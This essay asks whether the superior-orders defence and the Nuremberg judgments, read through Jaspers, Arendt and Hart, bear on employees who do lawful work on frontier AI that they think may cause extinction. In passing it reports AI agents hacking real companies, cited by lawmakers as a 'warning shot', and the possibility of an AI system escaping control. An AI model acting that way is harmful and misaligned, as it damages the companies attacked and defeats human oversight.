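# Lawful but dangerous work: superior orders, Nuremberg and employees of frontier AI companies

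## The defence of superior orders and why lawful work falls outside it

Superior orders is a plea in criminal law in which the accused admits the act but argues that the guilt belongs to the superior who ordered it. The plea dates back to at least 1474, when Peter von Hagenbach, a knight on trial for atrocities in the town of Breisach, said he had followed the Duke of Burgundy's orders. He was convicted and beheaded. Most people know the plea from the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, in which the Allied powers tried leading figures of Nazi Germany, and it is often called "the Nuremberg defence".

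A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of the people who do this work suspect that it could end in catastrophe, but continue under a manager's direction. How far they can be compared with the Nuremberg defendants depends on what the plea of superior orders is for, because the defendants were accused of crimes and training an AI model is currently legal. Three legal texts largely establish the plea's purpose.

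### From Article 8 to Article 33

The Allies expected the defendants to plead superior orders, so they ruled out that defence in the Charter that set up the tribunal. Under Article 8, reprinted in Cambridge University Press's *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, a defendant's obedience to his government or a superior "shall not free him from responsibility", even if the order came from Hitler. The judges could reduce his sentence because of the order if justice required it.

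The Nuremberg judges overstated slightly when they said that no one had ever recognised an order to kill or torture in breach of the law of war as a defence. Antonio Vallini, a professor of criminal law at Pisa, quotes a rule from a 1906 textbook that soldiers who commit violations on their commanders' orders may not be punished and that only the commanders are responsible. His paper *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (2026) adds that other scholars attacked the rule from the start. In 1921 Germany's supreme court acquitted a U-boat captain who had torpedoed a hospital ship on Admiralty orders that he believed to be lawful.

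The Nuremberg judges also wrote that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, kept this test when it restated the law of the trial as seven short rules in *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). Under Principle IV, acting on the order of a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him" (roughly, provided he could really have refused). The Commission left out Article 8's clause about lighter sentences, explaining in its commentary that it considered mitigation a matter for whichever court hears the case.

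The rule now in force at the International Criminal Court is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty of 1998, and it came out of a quarrel. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office writing privately in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, describes two camps. One held that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful, so it can never create a duty to obey and can never excuse. The other, with the United States at its head, answered that an army cannot function if soldiers question every order, and that a soldier who cannot tell in the fog of war whether an order is legal should not have to gamble on the answer. The negotiators gave something to each. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an order does not relieve the accused of responsibility unless all of the following hold:

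- the accused had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question;
- the accused did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

A second paragraph classes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice only people accused of war crimes can use the defence.

Scholars disagree about whether Article 33 is a retreat from Nuremberg. Vallini thinks it is not because, on his reading, the post-war courts already asked whether an order was plainly criminal. They almost always found that it was, since the acts were atrocious and the defendants were senior enough to know it. The dispute hardly matters for someone whose work is legal, because both the old rule and the new one apply only when a crime has been committed.

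### No crime, nothing to plead

The plea of superior orders arises only after a superior has ordered a crime, the accused has committed it in obedience to that order, and the accused has been charged.

A case that German judges heard at Leipzig in 1921 has all of these parts. A German submarine had sunk the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, and its commander ordered the crew to fire on the unarmed survivors. Two lieutenants, Dithmar and Boldt, obeyed. At their trial they pleaded the order, and the judges convicted them, because every naval officer knew that such a killing was criminal. (A later ruling overturned the convictions, on the ground that the commander, who had fled, bore most of the guilt.)

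If the commander had instead ordered the two men to haul the survivors aboard, they would still have been obeying an order, but no prosecutor would have brought a charge, so nobody would have needed a defence.

All of these texts deal with crimes, and none contains a rule about obeying an order to do something legal. Article 33 applies when a person has committed "a crime within the jurisdiction of the Court". Principle I of the 1950 rules, on which the others build, concerns "an act which constitutes a crime under international law", and another principle adds that it makes no difference if national law imposes no penalty for that crime. The Charter applied to people charged with the crimes it listed.

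The closest the law comes to covering lawful work is a hypothetical case from Vallini. A superior orders a soldier to move some weapons to a certain place, an ordinary and lawful task. The soldier leaves them where a band of mercenaries will pick them up and massacre civilians. Although the order is lawful, the soldier may still be guilty as an accomplice. But even in this case, his guilt depends on his link to a crime, the massacre.

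### An engineer with a 10 per cent estimate

A hypothetical engineer trains models at a frontier AI company. She is a rank-and-file employee who sets up training runs, monitors them and fixes what breaks, while other people decide what the company builds and how fast. She breaks no law and can resign at any time. She also believes there is a 10 per cent chance that systems of this kind will cause human extinction. The figure is a stipulation, and the example depends on her sincerely believing it and still going to work.

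She has committed no crime, so she does not need the defence. It would also fit her badly, because Article 33 requires a legal obligation to obey. The Court's judges first interpreted that phrase in June 2024, in the case of Al Hassan, who had served the armed group Ansar Dine while it ruled Timbuktu. They accepted that the defence can reach beyond soldiers of a recognised state. Langmack defends them on this point in Articles of War, arguing that people under Ansar Dine stood in a hierarchy and faced severe punishment for disobeying, regardless of how lawyers in The Hague viewed its decrees. But as Vallini reports the ruling, a civilian hierarchy counts only if it mimics a military one. He explains this limit by the purpose of the defence, which is to make allowance for people whom an institution has trained to obey by reflex. A company whose most severe sanction is dismissal does not have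 that kind of hierarchy.

She could not plead duress either, a separate defence for people who act under threat. The statute of the International Criminal Court limits it to threats of imminent death or serious bodily harm, so the threat of losing a salary would not qualify. She also has a moral choice, in the ordinary sense of the words, because she can resign.

The Al Hassan judges narrowed the defence further, perhaps by accident, by holding that superior orders is available only to a person who commits a crime, and not to one who helps or contributes. Langmack finds no such limit in the drafting records and points out that a soldier ordered to assist a crime from a distant command centre may find its legality even harder to judge. Vallini calls the result paradoxical, because the person who did the worse thing could plead the order while the helper could not. Both are probably right,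 and later judges may well agree. But if the ruling stands, someone whose part in a disaster was one contribution among many could not use the defence even if her work were criminal.

So the engineer has no need of the plea, and if she ever did need it she would almost certainly fail to qualify.

### The black flag

The requirement that an order not be manifestly unlawful is the part of the doctrine that seems to offer a worker some guidance. The Al Hassan judges described an objective standard, under which the illegality must be "obvious and self-evident to a reasonable person in the circumstances". Israeli judges had earlier said that the illegality flies like a black flag above the order, first in a 1957 ruling on the massacre at Kafr Qasim and again at the trial of Adolf Eichmann.

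The manifest illegality standard defeats the defence of a subordinate who obeyed, and it also determines when a subordinate must refuse. Green (1993), in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict*, finds in customary law a duty to disobey orders so manifestly illegal that the subordinate must have known, or ought to have known, they were unlawful.

Firing on survivors in the water is an easy case. A harder one came up in 1948, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals in the High Command case. Among other things, the generals had passed on orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications. The law of war was unclear on whether an army could do this, and according to Vallini, the judges in effect acquitted the generals on that point because the orders were not manifestly criminal. He explains such cases more generally by arguing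 that war crimes are excesses of violence that war otherwise permits, so a soldier has to recognise where permitted violence ends, which takes more discernment than recognising violence itself.

The standard therefore depends on how visible the illegality is. The amount of harm matters only indirectly, because great atrocities are usually illegal, and obviously so. The harm the engineer fears is larger than anything the Nuremberg judges considered, but her instructions are lawful, so she would find no illegality however carefully she examined them.

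The engineer would be wrong to take comfort from this. The prosecutors of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that murdered Jews and others behind the eastern front, conceded that a subordinate may normally assume that orders are lawful and need not make elaborate enquiries. That presumption is sensible for someone unsure about the law. The engineer is sure about the law but doubts whether people will survive what she is building, and a presumption of legality has no bearing on that doubt.

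### Justification, excuse, immunity and recklessness

People who ask whether the law "lets her off" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about cases like hers comes from switching between those meanings.

A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong, all things considered. Breaking a neighbour's window is normally wrong, for example, but a passer-by who does it to pull a child out of a burning house does the right thing.

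When a person has an excuse, the act was still wrong, but the person is wholly or partly cleared of blame. For example, a nurse might give a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. The patient should not have received the drug, but the nurse is not to blame.

Criminal lawyers treat superior orders, where the defence works at all, as an excuse rather than a justification. Vallini argues that it must be an excuse, because an order that justified a crime would make the crime lawful. A woman who killed a soldier sent to rape her would then be a murderer, since self-defence is available only against unlawful acts. She could not claim compensation, and anyone who had helped the soldier would have assisted in a lawful act. These results are absurd, so the act must remain wrong even if the order excuses the person who carried it out.

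Immunity from punishment protects a person from a legal penalty, but it does not settle whether the act was wrong or the person blameworthy. If a diplomat speeds past a school, the host country may not prosecute her, yet her driving is as bad as anyone else's at that speed. Article 27 of the Rome Statute also separates immunity from guilt. It prevents an official's immunity from blocking a trial and leaves the verdict to the judges.

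Recklessness is different because it is a ground for blame. It means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm. For example, a man is reckless if he knows his brakes have been failing all week but drives down the hill to work anyway because the garage is inconvenient to get to. He doesn't want to hit anyone and probably won't, but people would blame him even if no accident happened.

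Vallini gives a similar example, in which a pilot's superior orders him to bomb what he describes as an arms depot, but the site is full of civilians. If the pilot believed what he was told, he has committed no international crime, even if a more careful man would have checked. If he suspected the truth and accepted the risk, he can be guilty of one, though in Vallini's view not under the Rome Statute. The statute ordinarily requires that a person mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent expects that it will not occur. Like the pilot who suspected the truth, she knows of the risk and goes ahead. Her case differs because bombing civilians is a crime whoever does it, and because the word "unjustifiable" leaves her room to argue that her risk is worth taking.

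Two questions about the employee remain. The first is whether the lawfulness of her work excuses her. It protects her from punishment, since no court can convict her of breaking a law that does not exist. Whether it also makes the work right, or lifts the blame if the work is wrong, is a separate question. The second is whether Nuremberg bears on her at all. One answer is that it cannot, because the tribunal judged crimes and she has committed none. The other is that the defendants' deeper fault was to hand their judgment over to an authority, and that a person can do that by deferring to the law as easily as by obeying a commanding officer.

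## The view that workers may rely on the law

On the view that workers may rely on the law, the engineer with the 10 per cent estimate does nothing blameworthy by doing her job as long as it is legal, though she may vote and campaign for stricter rules. On this view, she is in the same position as a man who fits brakes at a car factory. He knows that some of the cars he works on will kill people. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, yet hardly anyone thinks he needs an excuse for going to work. Lawmakers have set crash standards, speed limits and rules about who may drive, and he leaves it to them to judge whether cars are worth the deaths.

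Three arguments support this view, but each would prove something different. The argument from fair notice would show that a worker should be immune from punishment. The argument that legality is evidence about the risk would show that she has an excuse. Only the argument about who has the authority to decide would show that her work is justified.

### Fair notice

People need to know in advance what others will hold them to account for. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of William McBoyle for having an aeroplane that he knew to be stolen moved from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal statute made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. An aeroplane arguably fits that definition, but the Court ruled for McBoyle because most people who hear "vehicle" picture something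 that moves on land. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted that thieves don't usually read the statute first, but he thought they were still entitled to fair warning.

The engineer's claim to such protection is stronger than McBoyle's because she has broken no law on any reading. She took the job, and perhaps took out a mortgage, on the understanding that the work was legal. If a legislature decides in 2035 that training these models was monstrous, it can ban the work from then on, but it would be unfair to imprison her for what she did in 2026. Lawyers call this principle nullum crimen sine lege (no crime without a law), and defendants at Nuremberg invoked it too.

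But McBoyle's case also shows that the argument proves little. He had still moved an aeroplane that he knew was stolen, and the ruling was no reason to think better of him.

A defender of the view might answer that people may deserve notice of moral standards as well as legal ones, because blame can also do damage, such as ending a career or a friendship. This is right in some cases. The chemists who put CFCs into refrigerators in the 1930s had no way of knowing about the ozone layer, and it would be silly to blame them for damaging it. But the engineer knows about the danger, and she did not need a statute to know that other people's lives matter. Fair notice therefore protects her from prison, but it excuses people from blame only if they did not foresee the danger.

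### Legality as evidence

The second argument is that lawmakers may be better judges of a risk than the worker is. In *The Obligation to Obey* (1985), Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagines using tools at work that could injure passers-by. Government experts, whose judgement is much more reliable than his, have written safety regulations for the tools, so he ought to follow the regulations. He compares the law in such cases to a knowledgeable friend.

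The argument is stronger than it first looks, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. The engineer may know more than any senator about the chance of a disaster, but she has no special knowledge of what everyone else stands to gain or lose by taking that chance. A legislature can hear from patients who want new medicines, workers who fear for their jobs, and others. If its members have listened to all of them and left the work legal, she has some reason to doubt her own judgment.

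How much reason depends on whether the legislature would have acted if the risk were unacceptable. Suppose she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, about whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose also that lawmakers who had studied the matter would ban an unacceptable activity 80 per cent of the time, and would mistakenly ban an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If they study it and leave it legal, she should move to about 82 per cent. Now suppose that they have barely looked, so that they would ban an unacceptable activity 5 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 2 per cent of the time. She should then move only to about 51 per cent. (These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would behave in the same way.)

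Raz's example concerns regulations that tell a worker what to do, and he does not discuss what to infer when there are none. If you eat a mushroom in front of a friend, the friend's silence is some evidence that it is safe, but only if the friend knows about mushrooms and sees you eat it. Similarly, a lack of regulation is some evidence that work is safe only if regulators understand the work and know it is being done.

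Some lawmakers have been following frontier AI and are worried about it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI, describes recent behaviour by AI agents, including the hacking of real companies, as alarming and as a "warning shot". These lawmakers don't speak for every legislature, but they are among those who know the subject best, and they don't find the risk acceptable. An employee who takes the legality of her work as a sign that lawmakers accept the risk has to account for their view.

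If the evidence were good, it would give the engineer an excuse. Like the nurse who trusted the pharmacy's label, she would have relied on a source that deserved her trust, and she would not be to blame if it was wrong. But she has this excuse only if the evidence changed her mind. If she has taken the law into account and still thinks the risk is far too high, she cannot say that the law persuaded her otherwise.

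### Who decides when citizens disagree

The argument from authority does not depend on lawmakers knowing more than the worker. The engineer might think a 10 per cent risk of extinction is outrageous, while her neighbour, whose daughter has an incurable disease, thinks it is worth taking for a cure. Argument may never settle their disagreement, and they can't each have their own policy, because the AI systems would expose both households to the same risk.

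Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, has built a theory of law on situations like this one, which he calls the "circumstances of politics". *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* explains these as a felt need for a common decision in the face of disagreement. In his book *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that every citizen has a right to take part in such decisions on equal terms, and that the point of law is to let people act together although they disagree. He values voting for more than its convenience, and describes majority decision as "a respectful procedure" because it counts each person's view equally (quoted in Eisgruber, *Democracy and Disagreement*, 2002). If Waldron is right, the engineer can't exempt herself from a common decision on the grounds that she has the better argument, because everyone on the losing side thinks the same.

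Raz's theory supports the engineer's employer less than Waldron's argument does. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when people do better, by their own reasons, if they follow it than if they decide for themselves. He defends the idea again in *The Problem of Authority*, against critics who say that it leaves out the special bond between a government and the people it governs. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that his test does not capture the conditions under which a democracy's authority is legitimate. Whether or not these criticisms are right, Raz's test, unlike Waldron's argument, makes the law's claim on the engineer depend partly on how much she knows.

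The economist Milton Friedman applied a similar idea to business in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argues that an executive is an agent of the company's owners and should make them as much money as possible within "the rules of the game". He says an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest warrants is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him. When people reply that the problem is too urgent to wait for politics, Friedman answers that they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now want to get their way by "undemocratic procedures". In 2020 *The New York Times* invited twenty commentators to respond to the essay. By the count in the Hoover Institution's *Friedman's Critics Miss Mark*, six basically agreed with him and thirteen were negative or very negative.

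Executives make this argument about technology. In 2019 Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, defended its work for the US immigration authorities in *The Washington Post* on the ground that elected officials, not the heads of technology companies, should make policy. Edward Teller made a similar argument in July 1945, when his fellow physicist Leo Szilard sought his support for a petition against using the atomic bomb. Teller replied that the scientists had no special say in the weapon's use just because they happened to have built it, and that the responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, who would need to be told the facts. Yet he did not think that leaving the decision to the public absolved him. He opened the same letter by saying that he had no hope of clearing his conscience.

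If the argument is sound, an employee who contributes to a risk that the public has accepted through a fair procedure is no longer deciding on her own to endanger other people's lives. Her work may then not be wrong at all, rather than wrong but excusable. Philosophers have the same debate about soldiers who fight in an unjust war that their parliament approved.

The argument rules out less than its defenders tend to suggest. In another of Raz's examples, a citizen opposes the government's policy of allowing nuclear power stations. Raz thinks this citizen should not illegally block the roads to the construction sites, because that would weaken a reasonably just government's ability to do its work. But nothing in the example obliges him to help build the stations. Friedman also allows that an executive, as a private person, may refuse to work for particular companies or leave his job. An engineer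 can resign without claiming power over anyone, whereas if she secretly sabotaged a training run, she would be claiming a power that nobody gave her.

The defender can accept all this, since he only has to show that the engineer may stay. But when the law only permits work, the public has not decided that anyone should do it. A legislature that legalises boxing has not told anyone to box, and a boxer who is about to fight a man with a damaged heart can't say that the voters made the choice for him. To make the engineer's choice for her, the public would have to do something more like asking for the work to be done, knowing the risk. Informal pressure from officials would not count as such a request. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter alleging that US officials were pushing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military uses. If that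 is true, the pressure still lacks the authority of a public vote, because citizens never held one.

The argument from authority also applies only if there is a decision to defer to, even if that decision is just to permit the work. Waldron defends respect for what legislatures do after people have argued and voted, and it is an open question whether any legislature has yet made a decision about extinction risk from AI.

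### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a statement published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked governments to prepare for such a decision. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the work of building their successors. The statement does not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

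*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from the first day, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,200 by 29 July. The blogger Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 on 2 August, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put it at roughly 1,400 in September.

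Senior leaders signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Not all the signatories share the engineer's fears. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

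Some of the signatories' comments come close to the argument from authority. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed with his company that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress, but added that the public can't make such decisions without information about what the companies are doing. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now because she thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments. Swante Scholz of Google worried that it was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta wrote that every individual has a responsibility to uphold the right development of the technology, which seems closer to the opposite view.

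None of these four people claims to be excused because the work is legal, and none explains why they stay. The nearest thing to an explanation is a point about competition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* identifies the statement's key sentence as the one about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. That pressure may explain why a company keeps going, but not why an employee does, because she can leave without waiting for a treaty.

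One signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before his shares would have vested, and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and also signed, publicly supported the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His figure makes the engineer's estimate seem less contrived. The work was equally legal for both men, so its legality can't explain why Coxon resigned and Hubinger had not.

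A defender of the view can still find something to admire in signing and staying. People don't call someone a hypocrite for campaigning for higher taxes while paying only what she currently owes. On Waldron's account of politics, people who lose an argument should obey the rules and try again. The comparison works as long as the country can still change course later. A low tax rate can be raised next year, but if the engineer is right about the danger, the disaster could happen before the law is changed.

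### Engineering codes

The most familiar objection to this view is that the law sets only a minimum. It is legal to break a promise to a dying friend, but nobody would accept that as an answer to the friend's family. Engineers have long written this principle into their professional codes. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires members to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. If an engineer's judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, is closer to the work of an engineer at an AI company. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, the code requires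 that they be reassessed frequently as the system evolves in use, or that the system not be deployed.

The defender can reasonably reply that many people who train AI models belong to neither society and need no licence to work. Nor can "paramount" mean that no risk is allowed, because engineers build dams and aircraft, and some of those fail. A bridge engineer puts safety first by meeting published load standards with a margin to spare, but there is no comparable standard for the chance that an AI system escapes control. Until the profession agrees on one, the defender says, an engineer who follows the codes must still rely on her private judgement, which was the starting point of the argument from authority.

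That reply refutes the idea that the codes simply tell her to quit, but it doesn't show that legality is enough. Friedman himself wanted executives to respect the rules embodied in "ethical custom" as well as in law, and a profession's code is a clear case of ethical custom. The duty to report danger also applies without any agreed standard of acceptable risk, and the argument from authority gives her a separate reason to accept that duty. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a letter, reported by The Hill, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. If lawmakers depend on employees to learn how dangerous the work is, an employee who keeps quiet is relying on the judgement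 of people she has helped to keep uninformed.

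## The view that Nuremberg's lasting lesson is moral

According to a second view, the engineer repeats a mistake of the Nuremberg defendants if she lets the law decide for her, though she is committing nothing like their crimes. Many of them had also acted within their own country's law, and the judges did not accept that as a defence. People who hold this view conclude that everyone must be able to tell right from wrong without the law's help.

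### Crimes that German law allowed

Wilhelm Frick, a lawyer who was Hitler's interior minister for ten years, did much of his harm through legislation. He drafted and signed laws that shut Jews out of the professions and took their property. In 1943 he signed a decree that put them outside the protection of the law and handed them over to the Gestapo. This work was almost certainly legal in Germany, since Frick was writing the law himself, but the judges at the main Nuremberg trial cited these laws when they convicted him and sentenced him to death.

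The Allies had prepared for defendants like Frick. Article 6(c) of the Charter listed crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement and deportation of civilians and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. These were crimes "whether or not in violation of the domestic law of the country where perpetrated". In 1950 the International Law Commission made this a general rule. Under Principle II, a person who commits a crime under international law remains responsible for it even if his own country's law imposes no penalty.

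According to the moral argument, if German law could not excuse Frick, then he ought to have seen that what he was doing was wrong even though German law allowed it. To see that, he would have had to rely on his own moral judgement. If it is fair to expect this of an official whose government commands a wrong, it is even fairer to expect it of an engineer whose government merely permits one, because she can resign without having to defy the state, as the official would.

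The claim that German law allowed the crimes needs qualifying, because Germany never repealed its law against murder and never published a statute authorising the death camps. Hannah Arendt's 1964 talk *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, reprinted in *The Montréal Review* in 2023, nevertheless describes the killing as part of a legal order. She argues that for most of the murderers it was enough that everything happened according to Hitler's will, which was the law of the land. She is probably right about how they saw it, but the claim is easier to support for published decrees like Frick's than for the killings.

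### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

If the engineer is guilty of something that is not a crime, what kind of guilt is it, and who may accuse her of it? The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his post at Heidelberg in 1937, took up these questions in lectures soon after Germany's defeat. *The Question of German Guilt* (Jaspers, 1947) separates four kinds of guilt and assigns each its own judge.

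| Kind of guilt | What a person is guilty of | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable acts that break unequivocal laws | A court |
| Political | Belonging to a state that does wrong, since citizens share responsibility for how their country is governed | After a war, the victor |
| Moral | Her own deeds, including those she did under orders | Her conscience, and people close to her |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do what she could to stop wrongs that she knew about | God alone |

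The engineer has no criminal guilt. Joseph Koterski, who introduced a later edition of the book, takes "law" to include natural law, meaning moral principles that hold whatever governments decide. Even on his reading, criminal guilt requires a conviction by a court, and no court will convict her. Her political guilt is no greater than her neighbours'. If their government lets companies risk everyone's lives, all of them, including those who have never used a chatbot, are answerable for it.

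If the employee is guilty of anything more than her neighbours are, it is moral guilt. Jaspers holds that every deed, not only a crime, remains open to moral judgement, and that it is never simply true that "orders are orders". Metaphysical guilt is broader still, since she could resign, move to the country and still be guilty in this sense if she then did nothing to prevent the disaster.

Jaspers was more lenient towards ordinary people than the table suggests. In *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, he told Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, that everyone had been in a position to know that the state was criminal, but that most people had not made this clear to themselves. For most of those who had not, he spoke only of political liability, not moral guilt.

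The engineer can't ask for the same leniency, because she has recognized the danger and even put a number on it. This seems unfair, since a colleague who has never thought about the risk is judged less harshly, although she is more honest than he is. Jaspers's book partly corrects this by counting people who conveniently closed their eyes among the morally guilty, along with people who let themselves be bought with personal advantages. The colleague is better off only if he failed to notice the danger, not if he avoids the subject because his shares vest in March.

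Distinctions like these are easy to abuse. Jaspers's American publisher says the lectures attracted wide attention among German intellectuals and students, but Felix Lieb, who has studied the reactions of the time, finds that the book received very little notice and that Germans welcomed its distinctions as a way to deflect accusations. An AI company's employee could deflect them in the same way by admitting only to political guilt, which she shares with the whole electorate.

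### Arendt on obedience and support

Arendt thinks that the word "obedience" does not apply to free adults outside religion, and so she rejects the common view that obedience lowers a person's responsibility. A child who refuses to cooperate with its parents is helpless because it depends on them. A political leader, however, depends on other people to accomplish anything, good or bad, and if enough of them refuse, he is the helpless one. So an adult who "obeys" him is in fact supporting him and his project. Arendt would therefore ask those who took part "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?"

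The point also applies to a company. A chief executive can't train a new model by himself. An engineer who restarts a failed training run at her manager's request is following an instruction, but she is also helping to build the model, and the company pays her well because it needs that help.

She might say that someone else would restart the run if she didn't. Arendt accepts that a bureaucracy works this way, with each person a replaceable cog. But a court tries an individual, so when a defendant answers that he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one, or why he went on being one under such circumstances. The same question makes sense outside a courtroom, and pointing to a willing replacement does not answer it.

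The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) examines how Arendt could reject obedience as a factor in politics when many readers had taken her to say that totalitarian rule reduced people to thoughtless puppets, who could not support anyone. The essay suggests that thoughtlessness may explain why so many people supported the regime so readily, but that they still supported it, and the regime could not have run without their support.

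Arendt allows one excuse, powerlessness, but she offers it to the people who withdrew. After the war, Germans who had stayed in their posts accused those who had retired into private life of shirking responsibility. Many who stayed said they had done so to prevent something worse, an argument Arendt rejects. She answers the charge of shirking by saying that nobody can be responsible for the state of the world without at least some political power. Powerlessness therefore excuses a person for failing to stop the regime, but not for working for it.

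Arendt argues that these people could not rely on the law. The black flag of manifest illegality is supposed to mark a criminal order as an exception, but in Germany criminal orders had become normal. In her account, Eichmann wanted to be a law-abiding citizen and saw the black flag over Himmler's autumn 1944 orders to stop the deportations.

They also could not rely on the moral rules that respectable people had taught them. Arendt says that members of respectable society were the first to give in, and swapped one set of values for another about as easily as a people might change its table manners. Those who refused had asked whether they could live with themselves if they took part. In her words, "they were unwilling to live together with a murderer—themselves". This took no special intelligence or education, only the habit of talking things over honestly with oneself. She expected doubters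 to be more reliable than people with firm principles, because doubters are used to making up their own minds.

The engineer can ask herself Arendt's question without consulting a lawyer. If in ten years a successor of the model she trained had killed a million people, she would have to live with having restarted the run and having thought at the time that something like this might happen.

One problem with the question is that the answer depends on the person as much as on the deed. An anxious engineer might resign over a trivial bug, while a cheerful one could live with almost anything. Eichmann seems to have lived with himself comfortably. Arendt thought this was because he never really held the inner conversation. Bettina Stangneth argues in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) that he was a committed Nazi who played the part of a dull official for the court, and several other historians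 agree that Arendt misjudged him. If they are right, he may have thought about what he was doing and approved of it.

Arendt partly concedes the point, since she says the moral issue hardly arises with convinced adherents, who could feel defeated but not guilty. Her test works best on people who go along with something they don't believe in. She thought the Third Reich had been full of such people, because few wholeheartedly agreed with its later crimes but a great many were willing to commit them. The engineer is much closer to this group than to the convinced adherents, because she does the work even though she thinks it may kill everyone.

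A defender of the first view will object that society can't function if everybody acts on private judgement. Arendt knew this argument well. Defendants from Nuremberg onwards had told their judges that no organised community could survive unrestricted freedom of conscience. But the people she admired only refused to help, without trying to govern anyone by their consciences, and a democracy can tolerate a good deal of such refusal.

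### Hart's separation of law and morals

Arendt's argument concerns a state in which the law had gone badly wrong, while H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, defended a claim about law in general. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) thought it clearer to say that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed" than to conclude, as some German jurists had after the war, that the worst Nazi statutes had never been law. Roughly, a rule is valid law if it meets the legal system's own tests, for example because a legislature passed it in the proper way. Its validity does not settle whether anyone ought to obey it, which is a moral question.

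Hart took this separation from the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin. Austin said that a court would still hang a man who broke a wicked statute and pleaded that it was contrary to the law of God. But he and Bentham both believed that people had a plain duty to resist laws that were wicked enough. Hart would reply to anyone who insists that the law is the law, "Law is not morality; do not let it supplant morality." He thought the Germans had gone wrong by assuming that a rule's validity settled the moral question.

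Hart's best-known sentence doesn't quite apply to the engineer, because she has no evil law to disobey. His less famous remark that a rule can deserve on every moral ground to be law without being one does apply to her. It is the counterpart of his point that a wicked rule can be law. Suppose that a ban on training models beyond a certain level of danger would be wise and just, but no legislature has passed one. A court can't enforce the ban and the engineer can't break it, but the reasons for it still exist, just as driving drunk was dangerous before it was illegal.

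Hart also points out that "ought" often has nothing to do with morality. A poisoner whose victim survives may think she ought to have given a second dose. When the engineer's manager tells her she ought to have caught a fault sooner, he may be right about what the project needed. She can agree, and even feel bad about it, without having considered whether the project should exist.

Hart's critics object that he separates law and morality too sharply. Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied the same year that Hart had ignored an internal "morality of order" necessary for making any law. On a view like Fuller's, someone could argue that Nuremberg discredits only the Nazis' corrupt imitation of law, and that a citizen of a decent state may still trust genuine law. But if the engineer's country has genuine law, she owes it obedience to its rules, and she already obeys them. Even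 perfect fidelity to law would not require her to do everything the rules permit.

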